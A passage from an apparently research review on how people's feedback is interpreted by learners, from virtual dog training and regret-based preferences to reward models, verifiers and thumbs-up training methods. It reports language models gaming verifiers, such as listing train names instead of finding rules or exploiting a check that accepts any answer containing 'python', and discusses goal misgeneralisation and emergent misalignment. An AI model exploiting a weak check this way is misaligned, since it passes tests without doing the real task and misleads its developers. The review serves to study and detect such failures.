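Each lap earns 2, and the dog can repeat it forever. Going straight to the house earns 4 once and ends the day. With ten moves a day, a dog that wants reward earns more by walking one lap before going home, for a total of 6, and with unlimited moves it never goes home. A dog that treats the feedback as labels doesn't have this problem, because every label is correct.

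A teacher who thought in terms of incentives could remove the loop by giving a reward of only 0.25 for correct moves that don't reach the house, which would bring the total for a lap to −1. (Potential shaping never creates such a loop, because it subtracts on the way back whatever it adds for moving forward.) The reinforcement account therefore predicts that people will avoid loops that yield a net positive reward, or remove them once a learner exploits them.

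In the first experiment, 39 people judged single moves by 24 different dogs, using a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Their feedback for the six moves in the table added up to +1.20 on average. Thirty-six of them created at least one profitable loop. The test for these loops took account of each person's own opinions about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like.

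In three later experiments, with 180 people each, participants taught a program that learned as they went. Some programs maximised reward, and others treated feedback as a signal. People taught the second kind the whole task. The reward-maximising programs learned to stay on the path but often didn't go into the house, and those better at maximising reward tended to be harder to teach. People didn't cut their rewards when a program exploited them. A simulated teacher that used incentives could teach every program, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

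This is strong evidence that people don't design feedback purely as an incentive, but the evidence that each reward marks a correct move is weaker. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their patterns of feedback, 15 used rewards to mark correct moves. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking the wrong way, so for them approval meant something like "you're allowed to be there".

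The signal-reading programs use Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each behaviour the teacher might want, and multiply it by the probability that a teacher with that goal would have given each piece of feedback:

P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(goal) × P(feedback₁ | goal) × P(feedback₂ | goal) × …

The program never adds up rewards, so it doesn't repeat loops to collect more of them. But it needs a rater model to supply the probabilities, and a program designed to treat feedback as labels for correct moves would misinterpret the 16 people who rewarded any step on the path.

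People also seem to treat feedback as a message when they think about its effects. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Praise for getting better

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, each dog either walked straight through the green squares, took a long detour around them, or took the shortest route that avoided them. In the third round, every dog took the long detour, and the experimenters compared the feedback on its first step.

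The step was the same for everyone, but people approved of it on average if the dog had been bad and disapproved otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner currently does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is the expected total if it behaves as usual throughout. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10.

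| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback (−50 to 50) | Advantage of the detour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

The advantage has the same sign as people's feedback in the first and last rows but not in the middle one. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no better or worse than before, yet people scolded it at least as much as the dog that had stopped taking the best route. They were probably also comparing the detour with the best route, regardless of what the dog had done before.

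MacGlashan and colleagues propose a learning rule called COACH, which makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the feedback. If people report advantages, COACH settles on behaviour that no small change would improve. The dog in the example first learns the detour, then is criticised for it and moves on to the shortest route. A learner that instead valued an action by the average of all its feedback would combine the early +6 with the later −4, get +1, and still treat the detour as mildly approved.

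Advantages also shrink as a learner adopts the right action, so praise should fade. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, praise faded, but not completely. After a dog had performed perfectly for two days, the six-move loop still earned 0.67 on average, and after seven perfect days it earned 0.19, too little to distinguish from zero. People still gave some reward for each correct step along the path. People may therefore give fewer or weaker approvals late in training without liking the behaviour less.

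### What silence means

COACH changes nothing when the trainer stays silent. But many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and seldom punish, so withholding a treat is also feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people used reward, punishment and silence to teach a virtual dog to run towards a rat, which could appear at any of twelve points around the screen.

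Their first two studies recruited partly from dog-training groups. In 125 of the 227 training sessions, people usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they usually punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones, and in three they seldom responded at all. By contrast, online workers who trained the same dog responded to both kinds of move in 151 of 178 sessions.

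Loftin and colleagues model a trainer who first decides whether a move was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the move seemed correct, and μ₋ if it seemed wrong. This gives

P(silence | correct move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The table uses an error rate of 5% and silence rates of 10% or 90%. The last column is for a learner who initially thought the move equally likely to be correct or wrong.

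| Trainer usually responds to | Silence after a correct move | Silence after a wrong move | Chance the move was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of move | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Correct moves only | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Wrong moves only | 86% | 14% | 86% |

An explicit reward raises the probability that a move is correct from 50% to 95% for all three trainers, so only the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. A learner that doesn't know its trainer's habits can estimate them from situations where it has already learned the correct move from explicit feedback. If silence in those situations mostly follows wrong moves, the learner can treat silence elsewhere as disapproval.

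With human trainers, a program that interpreted silence learned the whole behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored it. In simulations with a trainer who mostly rewarded, the program needed about 69 steps, while the version that ignored silence needed about 153. A version that wrongly assumed the trainer mostly punished failed in most runs because it treated each silence after a mistake as approval. The model assumes that a trainer's habits stay fixed, but one participant described rewarding every correct move at first and only some later, so silence stopped being a sign of error.

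### Falling short of the best available

The same question arises when people choose between two pieces of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the piece with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people respond instead to each piece's regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available.

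Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each step and starts three steps from its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater who sums rewards is indifferent between them. After the first clip the van needs one more step, for an overall total of −3, which is the best possible. After the second it needs five more, for an overall total of −7. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and a rater who compares regrets and whose choices follow the logistic curve would pick the first clip 98% of the time.

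If people judge by regret and the learner assumes that they sum rewards, the learner can fit their choices with a reward of 0 for each step towards the destination and −2 for each step away. Adding a constant to both numbers changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 fit just as well. With these rewards, a van that steps forward and back gets a total reward of 1 per round trip, so it can keep gaining reward indefinitely without making its delivery. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this kind of mistake.

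The constant causes trouble even when raters do sum rewards. A reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step produce the same choices between clips of equal length, but the second teaches the van to stay away from its destination. (The earlier result that noisy comparisons of fragments identify a reward function completely depended on comparing fragments of different lengths.)

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices don't have this weakness. With unlimited comparisons between all clips of a given length, every reward function that fits the choices has the same best policies as the true one, even if the rater never makes a mistake. This is because clips with zero regret rank above all others, and together they contain all the best actions in each situation and no other actions.

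The theorem also covers choices between gambles, which even a perfect ranking of outcomes doesn't determine. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9.

Much of the theorem's strength depends on the assumption that the rater already knows the best action in every situation, which may not be true for difficult work. The theorem also identifies only the best policies for one environment, and these may not be the best ones if the environment changes.

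To see which description fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten map. Each step cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and some squares had coins that added $1 or roadblocks that subtracted $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

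Regret predicted these choices slightly better than summed reward did. Based on the average errors that Knox and colleagues report, the regret model typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the summing model and 50% for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on how much each clip had improved the van's prospects, which a pure summing model can't explain. When there were few choices to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned with the summing model, but both models succeeded when there were many.

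The experiment can't show that people were judging the quality of decisions. Every move in the game had a predictable result, so regret depended only on the reward collected and on how the van's prospects had changed. People who looked only at what the van had gained and where it ended up would have made the same choices.

### Changing how people judge

If raters don't match the learner's assumptions, researchers can try to change how the raters judge instead of changing the assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the same rewards, so differences between the groups' choices should come from how people applied those rewards.

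In the first experiment, one group saw the summed reward of each clip, a second saw its regret, and a third saw neither. The instructions didn't ask anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices became more consistent with whichever number they saw. In the second experiment, the researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities, which also shifted their choices.

A closer match to the assumed model didn't always help the learner. Training people to use regret led to better reward functions than no training, but training them to sum rewards led to comparatively poor ones. One possible reason is that summed rewards leave more of the reward function undetermined, so a rater can follow the assumed model and still provide too little information. When people moved to a new game with different rewards, the training in summing carried over but the training in regret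 didn't, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings.

These results are useful for designing rating forms, but they also make ratings harder to interpret, because a rater model that fits people's judgements on one form may not fit the same people's judgements on another.

### From virtual dogs to chatbot answers

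Some of these distinctions disappear when people rate a single answer, as many chatbot ratings do. Ho and colleagues point out that feedback on one isolated act can't show whether the teacher meant it as an incentive or a signal. When a rater compares two answers to the same question, the best possible answer is the same for both, so the answer with less regret is the better one. Regret should matter more for long conversations and for AI agents that take many steps.

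A thumbs-up for one answer is different because the value of the best possible answer doesn't cancel out. Suppose the best answer to an easy question is worth 10 and the best answer to a hard one is worth only 4. A rater who judges by regret might reject an easy-question answer worth 8 and approve a hard-question answer worth 4. A learner that assumed a fixed threshold would conclude that the second answer was worth more. The delivery games used comparisons, so they didn't test whether people judge single answers this way.

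People can only praise improvement if they know something about past behaviour. A paid rater who sees unconnected answers knows little about it, but someone who uses the same chatbot every day may well approve of a mediocre answer because last week's was worse. Silence from a chatbot user is also harder to interpret than silence in the dog game. Loftin's trainers were watching every move, so not responding was usually a choice, whereas a chatbot user may never have noticed the feedback buttons.

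Studies of people who label data for AI systems provide more direct evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe work by Treiman and colleagues in which people judged differently when they believed their judgements would train an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own opinions to teach it a norm. They also cite Buyl and colleagues, who found that raters have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often apply them differently. A rater who enjoys a crude joke might still give it a thumbs-down because they think a chatbot shouldn't tell such jokes to children. The recorded rating doesn't show whether the rater disliked the joke or thought the model shouldn't tell it.

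## Training experiments in which models learn a different rule from the same labels

When people rate a real assistant's answers, nobody knows exactly which rule they are applying, so it is hard to check whether a model has learned it. Training experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the target rule.

Experimenters can also control how the labels fail to identify the target rule. *Ambiguous labels* are all correct, but some unintended rule fits them as well as the target rule does. *Wrong labels* contradict the target rule, so a model that fits them perfectly has learned something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes *goal misgeneralisation*, where a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training data, from *goal misspecification*, where the goal it receives is an imperfect substitute for the intended one. A developer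 can resolve an ambiguity by adding cases on which the rival rules disagree, but only if those cases are labelled correctly.

### Lists of train names

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that works out a train's label from its features. A verifier then applies the rule to the same trains and passes it if it labels them all correctly.

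In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car, but "train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound" also passes, although it describes no pattern. Helff and colleagues call such answers *reward shortcuts*. Some are obvious, such as GPT-5-mini's answer to one puzzle, which listed the eastbound trains from train0 to train9. GPT-5's answer to another puzzle looked like a rule, but it required the train to contain one of several cars identified by name, which amounts to a list as well.

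Helff and colleagues detect shortcuts with *isomorphic perturbation testing*. They rename every train and car, leave the colours and other features unchanged, and run the model's original answer again. If train0 becomes t1, for example, a rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones. The test requires only the answer, so it works on models whose internal activity and reasoning are hidden.

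| Answer | Old names | New names | Prediction for a new train with one green car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound if it has a red car | passes | passes | westbound |
| train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | passes | fails | none |
| Eastbound if it has no blue car | passes | passes | eastbound |

We added the last row to show what the test misses. Renaming the trains enforces an assumption that names don't matter, which removes every rule that mentions a name from the hypothesis class. It adds no information about which trains go east, and rules about features remain whether or not anyone intended them. The assumption suits these puzzles but could be wrong elsewhere, since real railways often number their trains by direction.

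Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles across 20 difficulty levels. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts by all the models at the ten easier levels and 458 at the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano produced 368 of them, but the other models combined also took more shortcuts at the harder levels. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when its reasoning effort was set higher.

| GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Real solutions among the hardest 250 |
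|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 44% |

With more effort, GPT-5-mini found many more real rules as well as more shortcuts (last column), so it seems to have used shortcuts mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed. This suggests a milder conclusion than that of Helff and colleagues, who write that models trained with verifiers abandon the search for rules.

They also blame reinforcement learning with verifiers, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models took no shortcuts. Comparing finished models is weak evidence for this. Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and Olmo-3 7B and 32B, two open models that did learn from verifiers, took no shortcuts either. (Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of this training, took 13.)

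A paired training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from a verifier that used renamed trains. For the copy with the ordinary verifier, they also tracked what score its answers would have earned after renaming. The two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The copy trained on renamed trains never developed a gap. Since only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. (Another approach, inoculation prompting, leaves the verifier alone and changes the instructions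 that the model sees in training.)

The "eastbound" and "westbound" labels were all correct, but they were ambiguous because both a rule and a list of names fit them. The model's training signal, however, was the verifier's "pass", and a pass for a list of names was wrong because the instructions called for a pattern. Ambiguity in the data that a verifier checks against can therefore cause errors in its verdicts.

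### Tests that accept wrong programs

Programming tests also accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses short Python exercises with about three tests each. A wrong program can pass all of an exercise's tests, and it will then pass every time the model writes it. An extended collection of about 105 tests per exercise catches many of these programs.

Zhang trained pairs of small models on the same 250 exercises, with the same settings and random seeds. In each pair, one model was rewarded using the original tests and the other using the extended tests. Zhang fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. After 400 training steps, the models trained with the original tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new exercises, scored with the extended tests, they scored 0.20 points lower than the other models, and the upper confidence limit for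 that difference was 0.75 points.

Under the original tests, 2,821 programs earned reward but then failed the extended tests. Zhang checked all of them and classed 48% as truly wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as invalid test inputs, time limits, or extended tests that rejected correct code, so the stricter verifier also gave wrong labels.

Zhang's exploratory analyses suggest that the many wrong rewards did little harm because the models never learned to exploit the tests. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests didn't grow during training. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models, though for one of them the experiment could have missed a modest rise. The training method compares several programs for the same exercise. When right and wrong programs all pass, they earn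 the same reward, so nothing pushes the model towards the wrong ones.

Listing names works on every train puzzle, so a model can learn it as a general strategy. This probably matters, because a mistake that passes the tests for one exercise usually doesn't help on the next.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study they describe, the verifier reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, but a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Averaged over questions, a right answer still earned 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, so training still favoured right answers. In another study, by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python",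 and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct verifier. Writing "python" earned the reward every time, which made it more reliable than trying to solve the problem.

Zhang's results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training. They don't show that leaky tests are safe, because a more capable model might find a general way to pass the same tests with faulty programs. However, developers can find the leaks in advance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model before training and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This measure predicted well which exercises would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

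Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates wrong answers to see which ones a verifier accepts. A deliberately weak mathematics checker, which took the first number it found as the answer, accepted 83% of them. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero. However, stricter checkers may also reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format.

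### Earlier experiments with games and robots

Researchers had seen the same problem before anyone trained language models this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as skilfully as before.

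Every reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the labels could not distinguish the two rules. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), tested the agent on levels where the coin's position was random. The agent collected the coin in 59% of them, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, so most of those coins were on the agent's route anyway. Without the baseline, the 59% could be mistaken for partial success.

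The agent went for the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Such evidence doesn't always work so quickly. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on location when the cheese was placed at random within a small region around the corner during training, even though going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward. It stopped relying on location only when the region was fairly large.

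Another maze experiment isolates an agent's inductive bias. After learning to reach a yellow line, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was a mistake, because the training rewards did not distinguish a rule based on colour from one based on shape.

Later work has tried to predict and prevent such choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers train agents to pursue one or two objects, then have them choose between pairs of objects they haven't seen together, to relate their preferences to their training history. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods. In two of its mazes, every method did well on levels where the true goal and its substitute coincided. The methods' results differed only on levels where the two didn't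 coincide, and there the agents that missed the true goal still reached the substitute skilfully.

In the coin game, the reward function was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. A reward function learned from comparisons can itself be wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They generated the comparisons from a known reward function, then used the reward models to train the robots.

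| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot's reward model scored nearly perfectly on new comparisons but had learned a bad reward. In most of the examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth gets a higher reward than one 10 cm in front, whether the model measures distance or just gives higher rewards to smaller signed numbers. But a spoon 20 cm behind the head is at −20, so the signed measure gives it an even higher reward. Training on the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the patient's head. The new comparisons didn't reveal the problem because they came from the same kind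 of examples.

Tien and colleagues tested wrong labels separately, for instance by reversing the labels on 10% of the comparisons at random. The robots then performed worse, while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Wrong labels and gaps in the training cases can therefore harm performance similarly, and it is hard to detect either problem from accuracy on familiar comparisons.

### Reward models trained on the same data

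If labels fit more than one rule, two reward models might match them equally well and still disagree about new answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines a network's starting values and the order or selection of its training data. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all trained on the same labels.

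The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on answers like those in the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in which new answer they scored highest. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top answers differed more than half the time, though this is still far below the 94% expected from random picks. The disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score highly on one of the reward models, because its answers moved further from those that people had rated.

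Like thumbs-up data, these human preferences surely included mistakes. All 25 models learned from the same mistakes, so mistakes alone can't explain why the models disagreed. The labels must have allowed different reward functions, and the seeds influenced which one each model learned. Pretraining seeds mattered more than the seeds used in the final training.

Combining several reward models, for example by taking their median score, made training more reliable, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. It did not prevent errors that all the reward models shared. Because of such errors, language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Agreement between reward models can't show whether a shared error came from the raters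 or from a misleading pattern in the examples.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preferences, keeping the underlying language model fixed and training only the small part that produces the score. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. On the usual logistic curve, raising the score of one of two equally scored answers by 2 increases the predicted preference for it from 50% to 88%. Adding a different constant to each model's scores would not remove the disagreement.

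Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. They then had the models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models had the same leanings before reward-model training.

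More comparisons reduced this difference but didn't reliably remove it. With roughly 100,000 comparisons, Llama-based and Gemma-based models became similar, but Qwen-based models still differed from both. "Freedom" and "love" are both reasonable answers, so the labels weren't wrong. The comparisons left it fairly open which answer to prefer, so the models' preferences depended on their pretraining.

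Language models pretrained on the same data can still generalise differently from the same safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small language models the same safety training and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of thousands of harmful requests. For two models from the same pretraining run, the failure rates across requests had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. The choice of data had a much larger influence on how often a model failed overall than on which requests it failed to refuse.

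*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further and used labels that contained no information. It trained two versions of OLMo-2, taken from different points in its development, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The two models learned different things. Since their answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what the models had already learned.

### Does pretraining favour the intended rule?

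Pretraining may also be a reason for optimism. The coin agent was trained from scratch, with no prior bias towards coins over the wall beside them. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text by people who talk about honesty, fairness and what someone probably meant. It may therefore learn "be honest" much more easily than "be honest except where the rater can't check", just as people find "green" easier than "grue". If so, ambiguous labels would do little harm, because training would usually settle on the intended rule.

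The train puzzles offer some support for this. GPT-4o failed 99% of the hardest puzzles and never listed names, although it could have passed them all that way. The paired training runs suggest that reinforcement learning with a weak verifier can overcome this tendency to avoid listing names.

Pretraining can also make a model more likely to learn an unintended rule. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes findings that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The examples fit both "give harmful advice on this subject" and "be harmful", and the model learns something closer to the broader rule.

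Some researchers try to shape a model's preferences between rules before training it on labels. In *midtraining*, they continue pretraining the model on documents that describe how it should behave and why. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were midtrained on different documents. This supports the idea that a developer can steer a model towards the intended rule, and confirms that the later examples didn't determine the values by themselves.

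*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such steering goes. Its models choose which of five ships to send on a trading voyage, and their motive could be either to follow a charter with seven rules or to make the most profit. The researchers first trained each model on 190 million tokens of documents they had written about dispatchers with one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. They then tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted. In another version of the experiment, 164 of the training examples (2%) favoured the motive that the documents did not describe.

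| Motive in the documents | Training examples | Model follows that motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | all ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | all ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

With purely ambiguous examples, the models mostly acted on the motive they had read about, as the optimistic reply predicts. The results are harder to interpret when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favour profit. "Make the most profit" then fits every example and the charter fits only 98% of them, so a learner that looks for a rule without exceptions should switch. The coin agent responded in the same way when 2% of its levels were informative. That was regarded as an improvement, whereas Baines and colleagues treat their result as a sign that midtraining is fragile.

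A developer who wants the charter, however, would consider those 164 examples wrong labels, and an error rate of 2% would be low for human raters. Independent mistakes would do less harm, but a bias that the raters share could have this effect. When Baines and colleagues used 10% of examples for each motive and left the other 80% ambiguous, both motives became weaker.

Midtraining was also less useful for rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The researchers trained models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. All the models learned these five, with or without midtraining on documents about the charter. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters gained less, rising from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules but gave no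 examples of anyone following them. This is a serious limitation, since the main attraction of midtraining is that it might cover situations nobody has demonstrated.

The effect of documents about the charter also depended on the training method. In a separate experiment with a Gemma 4 model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned by imitating ambiguous examples. When it learned by reinforcement on the same kind of ambiguous task, without writing out its reasoning, the documents made a difference of only 8 points, and the model mostly chose profit. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose profit. A model can therefore read about the intended rule, and even remember it, without acting on it. The exact figures may not carry over to commercial models, because the rules were invented,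 the task was artificial, and AI companies may do midtraining differently.

A developer may not notice when a model has learned a different rule. The charter model that had seen 2% of profit examples and the one that hadn't gave similar answers in ordinary conversation. Both had learned the charter, and they said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making money.

Asking a model to do the same task several times may not expose an ambiguity either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks whose descriptions fitted more than one program. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically, so comparing them would not have revealed the other interpretations. Comparing reward models from separate pretraining runs would probably work better,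 because they disagree more, but they are expensive to train and can still make the same mistake.

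## Thumbs-up data and rating records from deployed assistants

In the training experiments, researchers chose the rule behind the labels. When a company puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers, the labels come from users who never agreed on a rule, and most users don't vote. The company can still train a model on the votes, and researchers have tried to work out what users reward with them.

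### How a single vote changes a model

Methods that learn from comparisons need two answers to the same prompt. One of them, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes a language model more likely to write the preferred answer, without training a separate reward model. Thumbs votes arrive one at a time, so they don't fit this format. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs only single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. It keeps a fixed copy of the model from before training and gives answer y to prompt x the score

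r = ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model writes the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the fixed copy. If training has made an answer four times as likely, r is ln 4, or about 1.4. KTO compares r with a reference point z₀, which is roughly the average score of the answers the model now writes. The loss for one vote, which training tries to reduce, is

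approved: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

disapproved: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

where σ is the logistic curve of the usual reward model, β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set how much approvals and disapprovals count. An approval therefore pushes r up and a disapproval pushes it down.

The reference point in KTO comes from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a starting point. They tested the theory on gambles for money. KTO assumes a value curve of this general kind for every rater and doesn't learn it from the votes.

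Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed a close relative, BCO, that treats σ(r − δ) as the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. Their r is already multiplied by β, and δ is halfway between the average scores of the approved and disapproved answers. The loss is −ln σ(r − δ) for an approved answer and −ln(1 − σ(r − δ)) for a disapproved one. They prove that the losses for a good and a bad answer always add up to more than the DPO loss for the pair, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

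Suppose an answer has r = 1.4, the reference point is 0.4 in both methods, and β and the λs are 1. Then σ(1) = 0.73. In the table, "push" is how fast the loss changes with r.

| Vote | KTO loss | KTO push | BCO loss | BCO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 0.27 | 0.20 up | 0.31 | 0.27 up |
| Thumbs-down | 0.73 | 0.20 down | 1.31 | 0.73 down |

The methods differ most on surprising votes. If r is 5 above the reference point and a user votes the answer down, the push is 0.99 in BCO and 0.007 in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's small push as an advantage because such a vote may be a mistake, but they acknowledge that KTO could also ignore examples the model needs. An accidental thumbs-down leaves the same record as one from a user who caught a serious error.

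BCO and KTO also differ when many people vote on the same answer. If a share p of them approve, the BCO loss is lowest at r = δ + ln(p / (1 − p)), so an answer with 73% approval ends up one unit above the reference point δ. KTO with equal λs keeps raising r whenever more than half approve, so 51% and 99% approval both raise it, though at different speeds.

Both methods fit a score to approval, and neither formula includes the rater's reason for approving. If one rater likes confident answers and another takes confidence as a sign of truth, but they cast the same votes, the training is the same. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a small classifier, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes.

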